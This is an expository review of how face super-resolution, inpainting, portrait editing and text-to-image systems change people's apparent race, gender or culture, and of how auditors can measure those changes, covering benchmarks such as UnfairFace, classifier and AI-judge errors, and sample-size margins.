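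Combinations of attributes cause a similar problem. A set of pictures can be half women and half Black without containing a single Black woman. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation in Retrieval* (Oesterling, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2024) shows that image-search methods that balance a few attributes may still misrepresent such combinations. But checking every combination is impossible. According to Jung and colleagues, 27 attributes produce more than 7 billion groups, and measuring them all would take about as many samples as there are people on Earth. They limit the complexity of the combinations they consider and report the largest gap among those.

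*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) questions racial categories themselves. Interviewers decided people's race for the US census until 1960, when people could begin stating their own. A 1977 government directive set five groups, and a 1997 revision let people choose more than one. Hanna and colleagues also separate several meanings of "race", including how people identify, which box they tick on a form, how strangers see them, and what their skin and features look like. These can differ for the same person, and each suits different questions. For instance, discrimination by strangers depends on how they see someone, whereas voting has more to do with how a person identifies.

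A restored face shows only appearance, so a group-change rate can reflect only how an observer or classifier would label the face, not how the person identifies. Hanna and colleagues see some value in grouping faces by visible features such as skin tone, but warn against treating those features as race.

Jalal and colleagues wrote partly in response to this critique, and they propose obliviousness as the answer. If CPR holds for every grouping, nobody has to decide whether South Asians are a separate group. The algorithm then needs no labels, but an auditor still needs some to check the result, and whoever collected the training pictures has already decided who is represented in the prior.

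### Priority for disadvantaged groups

Hanna and colleagues also object to treating groups as interchangeable. They think equal rates ignore society's unequal treatment of the groups. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, they want fairness work to start from the injustices that oppressed groups themselves describe. Jalal and colleagues connect this argument to image completion, which Hanna and colleagues' paper does not discuss, and concede that CPR is at odds with giving historically oppressed minorities particular attention.

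On this view, giving a white man a Black face and giving a Black man a white face are different harms, because only the second adds to a long history of leaving Black people out of pictures. A developer could therefore give the disadvantaged group extra weight. If B in the example had twice the weight of A, posterior sampling would keep 69% of B and 39% of A, and 629 of the 1,000 outputs would show B.

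The obvious objection is that, with those numbers, most people in A would get a B face. Someone would also have to choose the weight and label the groups, which Hanna and colleagues distrust. Extra B faces could even harm B, since in a picture of a crime they could put more innocent people from B under suspicion. That risk also supports Hanna and colleagues' approach, because it shows why a developer should ask the people affected what harms them before choosing any weight. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* also proposes a framework based on harms rather than on equality for its own sake.

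### No completion without the person's own reference or consent

One can also refuse to choose a population. A person in a photograph is not a random draw from a country or a user base, and may object to having any stranger's features on their face, even features from the right group. On this view, a program should fill in a face only if the person consents or other photographs of them can supply the detail. Google has a stricter policy for the Pixel zoom and does not apply its generative model to people.

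A reference photograph narrows the prior from a population to one individual. It can settle the shape of a nose or the color of the eyes, which no choice of population can. But it only helps if the user already knows who is in the picture being completed. If police supplied a photograph of a suspect, the program could return the suspect's face from blurred footage of somebody else. A person's consent to a completion also doesn't make its details true.

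The rule would also stop people from restoring many old family photographs and crowd pictures, where nobody can give consent or find a second photograph. Its defenders can answer that leaving a face blurred loses no evidence, because all the information in the input is still there.

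## Auditing face super-resolution

Once a developer has chosen a target population, an auditor can measure how far a super-resolution program's output differs from it. The audit needs sharp original photos, because the auditor has to count how many people the program's output places in a different group. The audit has five steps.

1. Collect sharp photographs of faces with group labels, with enough faces in each group to give a reliable rate.
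2. Shrink every photograph in the same known way.
3. Restore each small picture with the program, several times if its outputs vary.
4. Run one classifier on the originals and the completions.
5. Calculate each group's group-change rate and its share of the outputs, and record which groups the changed faces moved to.

### The UnfairFace benchmark

Laszkiewicz and colleagues audited five methods in this way. The usual collections for training face generators have no race labels, so they started from FairFace, which has about 87,000 training photographs in seven racial categories of similar size. From these they drew UnfairFace, a set of about 20,000 photographs that copies the racial mix of the celebrity collection CelebA. More than 80% of its faces are labeled "White", while about ten pictures (0.05%) are labeled "Southeast Asian".

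They trained each method once on FairFace and once on UnfairFace. For the test they took 200 other faces per race, shrank them to 16×16 pixels and had each method enlarge them to 128×128. The methods were:

- PULSE, which searches StyleGAN's faces for one that shrinks to the input;
- pSp (Pixel2Style2Pixel), which replaces the search with a network that calculates StyleGAN's latent vector directly from the small picture;
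- fair-pSp, a version of pSp with extra training meant to preserve race;
- Posterior Sampling, the program that Jalal and colleagues built to follow the rule of that name;
- DDRM (denoising diffusion restoration models), which also aims to sample from the posterior but needs only about 20 denoising steps.

The table shows how often the race label changed and gives a score for violations of representation demographic parity (RDP). The score is zero when every race keeps its label equally often.

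| Method | Race changed, UnfairFace training | Race changed, FairFace training | RDP score, UnfairFace | RDP score, FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 65% | 59% | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| pSp | 56% | 37% | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| fair-pSp | 46% | 30% | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Posterior Sampling | 33% | 31% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DDRM | 68% | 36% | 0.70 | 0.05 |

DDRM depended most on its training data, with the worst fairness scores after training on UnfairFace and some of the best after training on FairFace. Posterior Sampling hardly changed, and its two-point difference could easily be chance. After training on UnfairFace, all five methods restored white faces comparatively well and did worst on Southeast Asian and Indian faces, the two rarest groups in that set. UnfairFace is less than a quarter the size of FairFace, so some of the difference between the columns may come from fewer pictures rather than from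 the racial mix.

Image-quality measures would not have revealed the problem. When trained on UnfairFace, DDRM and Posterior Sampling had the same score for structural similarity to the originals. DDRM even scored better on LPIPS, a measure designed to match human judgments of similarity, although it changed people's race about twice as often as Posterior Sampling.

A race label also does not capture some changes that matter to the person in the picture. The methods trained on UnfairFace failed to restore bindis and headscarves, and headscarves stayed blurry even after training on FairFace. A reconstruction that removes a woman's headscarf but keeps the label "Middle Eastern" counts as a success in the table. An auditor should therefore look at the pictures and count lost items like these separately.

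No method passed the statistical tests for RDP or proportional representation (PR) with either training set. A method can fail even when the gap is small, because the test multiplies the fairness score by the number of outputs and compares the result with a fixed threshold, which is 12.6 for seven groups. With 1,400 outputs, any PR score above 0.009 fails. The best PR score in the benchmark, 0.04 from DDRM after FairFace training, was still well above that limit. The worst was 1.49, from DDRM after UnfairFace training.

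### Calculating the RDP score

Suppose a program keeps the label of 90% of the people in one group, 50% in another and 40% in a third. The auditor divides each rate by their sum, 1.8, to get shares of 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22. If the program treated the groups equally, each share would be 1/3. Laszkiewicz and colleagues summarize the differences in two ways:

largest gap = 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17

chi-squared score = 3 × (0.167² + 0.056² + 0.111²) = 0.13

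The table above uses the chi-squared score. Dividing by the sum removes the overall success rate, so a program that kept the labels of 45%, 25% and 20% of people would get the same scores, despite keeping only half as many labels in each group. An audit report should therefore give each group's rate next to the score.

The paper defines the score with success rates, but its formula for estimating the score from data uses error rates, an inconsistency that anyone reusing the method also has to watch for. In the example, error rates of 10%, 50% and 60% would give a largest gap of 0.25 and a chi-squared score of 0.29.

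The published results match the definition. For DDRM trained on UnfairFace, the largest gap was 0.27. Its seven error rates average 68% and add up to 4.76, so no group's share of that total can exceed 1/4.76, or 0.21. Since no share can be below zero, a share can differ from an equal share of 1/7 by at most 0.14, which is less than the published gap.

A value of 0.27 is possible with success rates, and it shows how unequal the results were. The seven success rates average 32%, so they add up to 2.24. The best-treated race, evidently white, has a share of 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41 of that total, so its success rate is about 0.41 × 2.24, or 92%. The other six average only about 22%.

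### Restoring an averaged face

The 16×16 pictures still contain some evidence of a person's race. To see what the methods do when almost none is left, Laszkiewicz and colleagues averaged the test faces of each race, shrank the seven averages to 4×4 pixels and restored each one 100 times. They wanted the 700 outputs to show every race equally often.

When the models were trained on UnfairFace, the classifier labeled nearly all outputs from PULSE and DDRM as white. The published gaps imply shares of about 97% for PULSE, 94% for DDRM and 71% for Posterior Sampling. If the input contains no evidence of race, a perfect posterior sampler would reproduce the racial mix of the training data, so PULSE and DDRM seem to have exaggerated an already large imbalance.

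When trained on FairFace, DDRM and Posterior Sampling produced close to equal shares of every racial group except Black people, who remained heavily underrepresented. PULSE no longer produced any faces labeled white. Almost all its outputs were labeled "Southeast Asian" or "Latino Hispanic", and one of these labels accounted for about 63% of them. An auditor who checked only whether faces became whiter would have passed PULSE despite its still strong skew.

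One weakness of the test is that it pools the outputs from all seven averages. If a program used any skin tone left in each average to produce only faces of the matching race, the pooled outputs would be perfectly balanced even though no single input had led to varied faces. Checking the 100 outputs for each average separately would reveal this.

The test also doesn't work for pSp and fair-pSp, which always return the same face for the same input. Laszkiewicz and colleagues tried adding random noise to the averages so that these models would produce varied outputs. They don't recommend this yet, because nobody knows how much noise to add and the right amount may differ between models.

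### Errors in the race classifier

All these rates depend on a classifier. Laszkiewicz and colleagues used the one that comes with FairFace, which labels only about 71% of FairFace photographs correctly. To reduce the problem, they tested only on faces whose originals it had labeled correctly. The classifier can still mislabel the outputs, and every such mistake can look like a change of race. The filtering also removes people whose appearance is hard to classify, so the audit provides little evidence about how the methods treat them.

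The same classifier does much better in other studies. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports 90% accuracy for race on real portraits. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 95–96% on faces from two image generators. However, that test used only four racial categories, leaving out Middle Eastern and Latino or Hispanic faces because classifiers often confuse them with others. Its labels also came from the prompts, and a generator prompted for "Black women" may produce faces that are easier to classify than real ones.

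Using fewer categories thus makes the classifier more reliable but the audit less informative. Merging groups hides changes between them, and dropping Latino and Middle Eastern people leaves the effects on them unmeasured. Keeping these groups introduces errors, however, since *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) finds that the FairFace classifier often labels Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian. Auditors could measure skin tone instead of race, but Laszkiewicz and colleagues found automatic estimates of it unreliable on FairFace's photographs.

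Blur is a more serious problem, because many restored faces are blurry. In *Gone With the Bits*, a study of neural face compression, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize six skin types. When they blurred genuine photographs without compressing them, the classifier moved more than 30% of the African group to skin types that are rare in that group. In the other groups, this happened to at most 6%. An auditor relying on this classifier would report that a program lightens African faces even if it only blurs them.

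To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues also asked people to label original and heavily compressed faces. People's accuracy on African skin types fell by 32%, so the faces did look lighter. The classifier's accuracy fell further, and blur is a likely reason for the difference.

An auditor can use such human labels to correct the classifier's results. Suppose it labels 60% of the completions of Black people as Black. People then check a sample of completions, and it turns out that the classifier recognizes 70% of the faces that look Black to them and wrongly gives the label to 5% of the rest. If s is the true share of completions that look Black, then:

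0.60 = 0.70 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

This gives s = 0.55 / 0.65, or about 85%, so the group-change rate is about 15% instead of 40%. The auditor has to measure the two error rates separately for each group, using completions from the same program, because a classifier that was accurate on sharp photographs may fail on them.

### How many faces an audit needs

With n faces in a group and a measured rate r, the 95% margin of error is about:

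1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n)

For 200 faces and a rate of 50%, the margin of error is ±7 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such groups is ±10 points. Reducing each group's margin to ±3 points takes about 1,070 faces per group.

When an audit compares many groups, chance alone can produce a large gap between the highest and lowest rates. If all seven races had a true rate of 50%, the highest and lowest measured rates in samples of 200 would still differ by about 10 percentage points on average. A developer could easily present such a gap as an improvement, or a critic could present it as bias. The auditor should therefore decide in advance which groups to compare, or test all seven together as Laszkiewicz and colleagues did.

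Running the program ten times on each of 200 faces reduces the randomness that comes from the program, but the sample still contains only 200 people, not 2,000. This limitation is much more severe in the averaged-face test, which has 700 outputs from seven inputs.

These margins don't include classifier errors. A larger sample makes a biased measurement more precise without making it more accurate.

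### A gap that RDP missed

Ohayon and colleagues tested 11 face restorers for perceptual fairness (PF), their comparison of how far each group's restored images are from real ones. The four groups were old Asian, young Asian, old non-Asian and young non-Asian people.

No suitable labeled collection of faces existed, so the researchers made one. They took celebrity photographs and used an image generator to make four versions of each, with prompts such as "120 years old human, Asian". They kept a photograph only if the FairFace classifier put all four versions in the intended groups, which left 1,356 faces per group. The groups are closely matched because they all contain versions of the same photographs. However, the faces are synthetic and may reflect the generator's stereotypes of old or Asian people.

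They then shrank the faces by factors of 4 to 32. Seven of the methods produced completely wrong outputs at the two largest factors, so only four were tested at every factor. Results were best overall for young non-Asian people. Almost no completions kept both the age and the ethnicity of an old person, Asian or not, so the two old groups did about equally badly on RDP. But on PF, the completions of old Asian people were clearly further from the originals than those of old non-Asian people.

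Classifying age and ethnicity separately showed why. The restorers lost old age about equally often in both groups, but they preserved ethnicity better for non-Asian people. Suppose a restorer keeps the age of 5% of old people in each group, and the ethnicity of 90% of non-Asians and 40% of Asians. If these outcomes are independent, it keeps both for 4.5% of old non-Asians and 2% of old Asians, so a 50-point gap in ethnicity becomes a 2.5-point gap in the combined label.

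An RDP audit can also detect this gap, but only if the auditor thinks to check ethnicity on its own. PF detected it without that step, which is an advantage when an auditor doesn't know what to look for.

A weakness of PF is that its results can depend on the features used to measure distance. Ohayon and colleagues used the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images using features that a neural network extracts from them. With features from the FairFace classifier, old Asian people fared worse. Results with two general-purpose networks, DINOv2 and CLIP, were mostly the same, but the gap was smaller. With Inception-v3, old Asian people sometimes fared better. The separate check of ethnicity supports the FairFace result, but the FairFace classifier was also used to select the test faces and do that check, so its errors could affect the selection, the check and the PF result.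 An auditor who uses PF should report results for several feature networks and have people confirm the direction of any gap.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The five methods in the UnfairFace benchmark date from 2020 to 2022, and their outputs are only 128 pixels wide. An auditor can't apply the benchmark's percentages to a current product, but they still show what an audit should measure.

The problem persists. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) says that many super-resolution algorithms are still biased and struggle to recover a person's identity. *HonestFace* (2025), which presents a diffusion-based restorer, reports that two competing models, OSDFace and MGFR, alter eye or skin color. That report is a competing developer's comment on example images, and it gives no rates by group.

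Compression has had a more thorough audit. A neural compressor stores a face as a short code and then fills in what the code leaves out, so it faces much the same problem as super-resolution. Qiu and colleagues tested nine such models on 64×64-pixel faces. At the lowest setting they examined with human labelers, a face took up about 80 bits. Standard measures of image error were nearly the same for all races, yet skin-type accuracy fell sharply for the African group and stayed fairly stable for the others. All nine models showed racial bias, but their ranking depended on the feature, so auditing only one feature could lead to choosing the wrong model. Diffusion models did worst on skin type and best on eye type, while the model based on a generative adversarial network did the reverse.

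Hurtik and Sochor (2026), who work for the face-recognition company Innovatrics, got a more reassuring result for faces stored in 1,024 bytes. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, they measured whether recognition software could still match a compressed face to the right person. Compression widened the gap in error rates between groups by at most 1.7 percentage points, except with JPEG 2000, which added 3.4 to 5.0 points for skin tone. The two studies are compatible. Hurtik and Sochor allowed more than 30 times as many bits per pixel as Qiu and colleagues did at their lowest setting, so the compressed file determined far more of the face. When they halved the limit to 512 bytes, ordinary JPEG had gaps between ethnic groups of 8 to 12 points on one dataset. They also tested matching, which can succeed even if a face looks lighter.

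Super-resolution can make face recognition less accurate. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) gave a recognition program real low-resolution photographs and had it search a large gallery for the person shown. The program ranked the right person first 71% of the time when they enlarged the photographs by ordinary interpolation, but 52% of the time when they used a trained super-resolution network. Further training raised the latter figure to 64%. They did not break these results down by race. In a separate test of recognition programs without super-resolution, false matches were most common for African faces and least common for Caucasian faces, and training on shrunken pictures did not consistently narrow the gap.

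Processing after super-resolution can also change a face. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) examines reward models, which score pictures by how much people are likely to prefer them or how well they fit a prompt. Developers can adjust an image to raise its score. When the researchers did this to generated faces, between 36% and 89% of non-white faces became white, depending on the reward model, while white faces overwhelmingly stayed white. The experiment did not involve restored photographs, but it gives auditors a reason to test the final picture a product delivers as well as the super-resolution model's output.

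## Auditing inpainting and portrait editing

A low-resolution photograph gives weak evidence about the whole face, but inpainting and instruction-guided editing models receive part or all of the person in full detail, so auditors should count errors differently.

What an inpainting audit measures depends on what the mask covers. If half the face is visible, it almost determines the person's skin tone and hair color, so a fill that contradicts it is wrong for any target population. If the mask covers the whole face, the person's sex or race may be ambiguous, and the auditor needs a target population, as in super-resolution. If the mask covers only the body, the auditor can see the person's apparent group and measures what the model associates with that group.

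In editing, the original photograph is the reference for everything the user did not ask to change. A request to put someone in a suit is no reason to change their race, so the group-change rate should be zero for every group. At zero, representation demographic parity (RDP) and proportional representation (PR) both hold, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them. But a program that returned every photograph untouched would also score zero, so the auditor must also check that the requested edit was made.

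### Evidence on inpainting

Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, tested what the image model iGPT adds below a visible face. They cropped five female-looking and five male-looking faces made with StyleGAN below the neck and had iGPT complete each one eight times. iGPT had learned to predict each pixel from the ones before it, using 1.2 million web photographs from the ImageNet collection.

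Of the 40 completions of women, 21 (52.5%) showed a bikini or low-cut top. Of the 40 completions of men, 3 (7.5%) were shirtless or had a low-cut top, and 17 (42.5%) wore a suit or other work clothes. With the settings used, iGPT samples every pixel from its learned distribution, which amounts to posterior sampling from its own prior, so a faulty search can't explain the difference. Steed and Caliskan suggest that it may come from sexualized pictures of women on the web. But without a count of clothing in the ImageNet photographs, nobody can tell whether iGPT copied or exaggerated an imbalance. Each group's 40 completions also come from only five faces, so one unusual face could account for eight of them.

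A sampling method can also let the prior override the visible part of an image. In *Towards Coherent Image Inpainting Using Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2023) covered half of a portrait of a woman with black hair, and an older method called Blended kept filling the covered half with blond hair. Blended pastes the known half back into the picture at every denoising step, but nothing makes the model adjust the unknown half to match. The model instead reproduced the association between women and blond hair in its training data, CelebA-HQ.

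Zhang and colleagues' method, CoPaint, adjusts the whole picture at each step, including the masked half, until the predicted result matches the visible half. With the same diffusion model as Blended, it produced black hair. This is one example, but human raters saw the same kind of fault more widely. When they compared Blended with a slower version of CoPaint on half-covered celebrity faces, they preferred CoPaint for coherence by 72 percentage points. In another half-covered portrait, DDRM, one of the methods in the super-resolution benchmark, gave the two halves of the face different skin tones.

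Auditors can check for these faults without the original image by comparing the filled part with the visible part. In an evenly lit face, for example, a difference in skin tone between the two parts reveals an error. A coherent face can still be wrong in details that the visible part doesn't determine.

*FLUID* (Park, Shaheryar and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method for hiding people's identities by replacing their faces with other methods, including RePaint, a diffusion method that refills the masked face. RePaint kept the person's apparent gender in 87% of CelebA-HQ photographs and their age band in 62%. On FFHQ, a more varied set of Flickr photographs also used to train StyleGAN, the figures were 72% and 47%.

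Some of these changes are probably classifier errors. A gender classifier that was right on 95% of pictures would report a change in nearly 10% of faces even if none had changed. The drop between the two collections is harder to explain by classifier errors, unless the classifier also did much worse on the Flickr photographs. Park and colleagues don't break the figures down by group or measure changes of race.

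The evidence on inpainting is therefore much thinner than on super-resolution. It consists of ten faces, one portrait and a test without results by group, and none of it gives a group-change rate by race.

An auditor could obtain such rates by masking labeled photographs instead of shrinking them, using masks of several sizes. The classifier should not score the whole completed picture, because it may classify the person's race from the original part of the face and miss an error in the filled part. People may have to judge the filled part separately.

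### An audit of 5,040 edited portraits

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit, this time of portrait editing. It used 84 portraits from FairFace, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. None of its 20 edit requests mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Ten asked for an occupation, such as chief executive, surgeon or cleaner, and ten concerned vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair, growing old or receiving free meals. Three open-weight editors applied every request once to every portrait, producing 5,040 images.

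Two AI models, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, compared each result with its original and scored it from 1 to 5 on several scales. Seo and colleagues use the scores to define two kinds of failure:

- Soft erasure means that the editor returns a picture but largely ignores the request (an edit-success score of 2 or less).
- Stereotype replacement means that the editor changes the person's apparent race or gender without being asked (a change score of 3 or more, where 3 means that some features have changed ambiguously).

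They analyze skin tone separately, on a scale where 3 means no change and higher scores mean lighter skin.

Soft erasure affected 22% of the pictures from Step1X-Edit, 6% from FLUX.2-dev and 3% from Qwen-Edit. In one case, a request to show a Black man in his 40s with a disability left the portrait nearly unchanged. In another, a white man in his 60s kept his professional clothes when the request was to show him as a housekeeper.

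The editors lightened skin in 62–71% of their pictures. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. They changed a person's race less often, with an average rate across the three editors of 14% for Indian people and 1% for white people. The table shows how often each editor changed a person's race.

| Race of the person in the original | Average | Qwen-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
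|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 14% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 14% | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 13% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Black | 13% | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 12% | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| East Asian | 6% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| White | 1% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

White people had the lowest rate with every editor, but the group with the highest rate was different for each one. Southeast Asian people had the highest rate with Qwen-Edit and one of the lowest with Step1X-Edit, so an auditor who tested only one editor would not learn which group had the highest rate with the others.

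The 44% for white people suggests that part of the lightening has little to do with race. The editors may tend to produce bright, studio-like lighting. Very pale skin also leaves less room for lightening, which could widen the gap between groups. Neither explanation accounts well for the changes in facial features. When asked for a surgeon, one editor narrowed the nose of an Indian man in his 50s and lightened his skin. Seo and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with a "default-to-White tendency" but do not attribute it to the training data or any other cause.

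The audit's main limit is that it uses only 12 portraits per race. The 14% for Indian people comes from 720 pictures, which would give a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points if the pictures were independent. If all 60 edits of a portrait tended to succeed or fail together, the margin would be closer to ±20 points. The true margin is between the two. Seo and colleagues therefore present their rates as diagnostic evidence, not as estimates for whole populations.

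They also had 30 people rate 1,000 pictures, with three ratings for each picture. Half the pictures came from the main audit and half from a test of a remedy that added a description of the person's appearance to the request. The ratings confirm that skin-tone changes differed by race, but people saw much less lightening than the AI judges did. On the 500 pictures from the main audit, the AI judges' average score was 0.46 to 0.64 points above "no change", depending on the editor, while the human average was 0.18 to 0.22 points above. People and AI judges gave similar scores for changes of race. The direction of the racial gap in lightening is therefore better established than the 62–71% figure.

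People also rated the edits 0.5 to 0.9 points less successful than the AI judges did, so soft erasure is probably more common than the percentages above suggest.

A supplementary test of gender is less convincing. Seo and colleagues gave two of the editors 50 sentences about occupations, each with a photograph of a man and one of a woman. They report that 84% of FLUX.2-dev's results and 86% of Qwen-Edit's moved towards the stereotypical gender. But 40 of the 50 sentences contain a pronoun that matches the stereotype, as in "The nurse is very nice to patients so the chief thanked her." An editor that showed a woman for this sentence may only have followed the pronoun.

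### Changes of culture

An edit can also remove signs of a person's culture while leaving their race label unchanged. Seo and colleagues cite their earlier 2026 study, which found that edits meant to preserve identity can still systematically change a person's culture or identity. In one example from the portrait audit, an editor was asked to show a Middle Eastern woman in her 40s as a fashion model, and it removed cultural markers and lightened her hair.

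As in super-resolution, an auditor should count such losses separately. The auditor can list the visible items in each original, such as a headwrap, braids or religious jewelry, and count how many remain after the edit. Some requests make the count harder to interpret. If the request is for a surgeon, a surgical cap might reasonably replace a hat, but a request for a fashion model doesn't require removing a headscarf.

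### Edits to hair, hats and head position

Stereotypes about occupations may cause some of the changes that Seo and colleagues found. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested more ordinary requests, such as adding round glasses, dyeing hair red or turning the head. It evaluated about a million pictures from six models, including Google's Nano Banana and an earlier Qwen editor. Each photograph went through four edits in a row, as it might when a user keeps adjusting a picture.

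The researchers measured whether the model made the requested change, how closely face-recognition software still matched the result to the same person, and how many other features changed. They use "overedit" to mean an unrequested change, such as straightening someone's hair when the request was for a bob cut.

On the first measure, they found little or no bias by gender or skin tone for most models and most kinds of edit. They also found no clear trend across 17 requests for facial hair, which they had expected models might carry out better on men.

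Every edit weakened the match with the original person's identity, and for most models the average drop across the four edits was 22–33%. Only two models showed a consistent gap by gender or skin tone. The Qwen editor preserved women's identities less well than men's in one of the two photograph collections, and Flux-Dev did worse on people with darker skin. Flux-Dev is designed mainly to generate pictures and often turned people into cartoons, so its result is weak evidence about dedicated editors.

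The gaps between groups were clearest in overedits. Models generally overedited men more than women, and old faces more than young ones. In sessions that mixed all kinds of edits, every model except Flux-Dev made 39 to 52 overedits per 100 requests on dark-skinned men, compared with 22 to 35 on the next-worst group. Flux-Dev made far more on every group. Dark-skinned men were the worst-affected group in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and test. The exception was Nano Banana's edits to glasses and hats, where dark-skinned women were the worst affected.

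In these results, "no bias" means that Nair and colleagues found no prominent gap, which they define as a Wasserstein distance of more than 3 points between two groups' scores on a 100-point scale. They chose this cutoff because nearly all larger distances were statistically significant, which does not establish whether a 3-point gap matters to the people affected.

There are also far fewer people than pictures. The skin-tone results are based on 68 celebrities, including 16 dark-skinned men and 15 dark-skinned women. The comparison of old and young faces in the same collection includes only eight old people.

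The evaluation did not measure skin lightening or changes of race, so it doesn't contradict the audit by Seo and colleagues. An editor could add round glasses equally well to everyone on request and still lighten some people's skin. The requests also differ, since glasses evoke fewer stereotypes than jobs do.

### Checking a model used as a judge

Both studies use AI models to judge thousands of pictures, and errors in those judgments can create a gap between groups that the editor did not cause. Suppose an editor lightens 30% of the faces in each of two groups. The judging model flags 90% of the lightened faces in both groups, but it also flags 10% of the unchanged faces in the first group and 40% in the second. It would then report lightening for 34% of the first group and 55% of the second.

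This judge would still be right about 80% of the time overall, which is also how often the judge that Nair and colleagues used for overedits agreed with human annotators. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded eight features of each picture, such as hair color, beard and hat. Any unrequested difference from the previous picture counted as an overedit. Nair and colleagues checked the judge on 300 pictures made from 12 photographs, but they don't report agreement by group.

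An agreement rate of 80% means disagreement on about 1.6 features per picture. Apart from Flux-Dev, the models averaged only 0.14 to 0.28 overedits per request, so the judge's errors could easily distort the results. Many errors cancel out because they recur from one picture to the next, but some may not. In 96 cases, people described hair as neither straight nor curly, often because it was very short, and Gemini gave that label in only two. If it labels the same buzz cut straight in one picture and curly in the next, it records a false overedit. Such errors would inflate the overedit rate for dark-skinned men if short hair is more common among them than in the other groups.

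An auditor can test a judge as follows.

1. Withhold the person's race, gender and age. Seo and colleagues included all three in the judges' instructions, so the judges may have looked harder for lightening in some groups, or expected it.
2. Show the judge the same photograph as both original and edit. Any change it reports is a false alarm, and the auditor can compare the false-alarm rates between groups.
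3. Swap the original and the edit. A judge that reported lighter skin should now report darker skin.
4. Lighten photographs from every group by a known amount, and record how often the judge notices.
5. Have people rate a sample without seeing the judge's scores, and calculate their agreement separately for each group. With about 70 pictures per race, as in Seo and colleagues' sample, an agreement rate of 70% has a margin of error of at least ±11 points.

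Using two judges helps only if the rule for combining their scores is neutral. Seo and colleagues averaged their two judges' scores when these differed by at most one point, and rounded halves up. A 3 (no change in skin tone) and a 4 (slight lightening) therefore became a 4, which counted as lightening, while a 3 and a 2 (slight darkening) became a 3, which counted as no change. The rule was the same for every race, so it would not create a racial gap unless the judges disagreed more often about some groups. But it does raise the overall lightening rate, and may be one reason the AI scores were so much higher than the human ones. Reporting each judge's scores separately would avoid the problem.

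The model that judges the edits should preferably come from a different company than the editor. Nair and colleagues used a Google model to score how well each editor followed requests, and Google's Nano Banana came first. Nano Banana also did well in the face-recognition test, which used other software, so bias in the judging model is unlikely to fully explain its first place.

The face-recognition software also needs checking. Nair and colleagues found that it scored the original photographs of all groups about equally, but they had already removed photographs with low scores. In one collection they kept only those scoring above 0.95 out of 1, so the group averages could hardly have differed. A better check would use unselected photographs, including different pictures of the same person, to see whether the software recognizes members of every group equally well.

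Human raters are not neutral either. Of the 30 people who rated pictures for Seo and colleagues, 17 were white, eight were Black and one was Asian, although three of the seven groups in the portraits were East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. Raters may be worse at noticing changes in the features of groups they know less well. For skin tone, an auditor can also measure the color of the same patch of cheek before and after the edit. Comparing any change with the change in an object that should have kept its color, such as a white collar, helps to distinguish lighter skin from brighter lighting.

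## Auditing systems that turn text, speech and pictures into one another

A prompt for "a doctor", a photograph of someone from behind and a recording with a cough over one word are all ambiguous, and a model that fills in the missing detail relies on its prior. An image generator has to fill in some of it, because a picture of a doctor must show a particular person. A model that describes pictures or transcribes speech can instead leave out the person's sex or mark the word as inaudible.

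Prompts fit the comparison least well because there is no true original to check the output against. An auditor who knows who was photographed or what a speaker said can count errors. When a prompt asks for a picture of a doctor, no single picture is wrong, so the auditor has to compare the mix of many pictures with a target population.

### Faces from prompts that name no group

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* reports an audit of eight text-to-image models, four from Western developers (FLUX-Schnell, Proteus, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SANA) and four from Chinese ones (Hunyuan-DiT, Qwen-Image, Kolors and Wan2.1). The researchers collected 1,000 faces from each model using the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing", then used the FairFace classifier to sort the faces by gender, age and race.

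The audit measures skew by total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between each group's target share and its share of the pictures, then halves the sum. Suppose the target is 80% group A and 20% group B, and a model shows A in 95% of its pictures:

½ × (|0.80 − 0.95| + |0.20 − 0.05|) = 0.15

So 15 of every 100 pictures would have to switch from A to B. The same pictures would score 0.45 against a target of equal shares. The measure ignores direction, so a model that showed A in 65% of its pictures would also score 0.15 against the original target.

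For race, the distance from the world population was 0.23 to 0.74 in seven of the models, meaning that 23 to 74 of every 100 faces would need a different race label to match it. Proteus was even more skewed. Proteus, SANA and Kolors showed white people in more than 80% of their pictures, compared with about 11% of the world population. Hunyuan was also far from the world population, but about 90% of its faces were Asian.

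The world reference is a rough estimate. The United Nations publishes population figures by country but not by race, so the researchers assigned each country to one racial group, using census data for mixed populations such as the United States'. They grouped India, Latin America and the Middle East under "Others" because both the classifier and human raters often confused these groups. A model could therefore match the reference for "Others" without generating any Indian faces.

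Most of the Chinese models showed too many white faces for China as well as for the world, so they would also miss a national target, which a developer who serves one country might prefer to a worldwide one.

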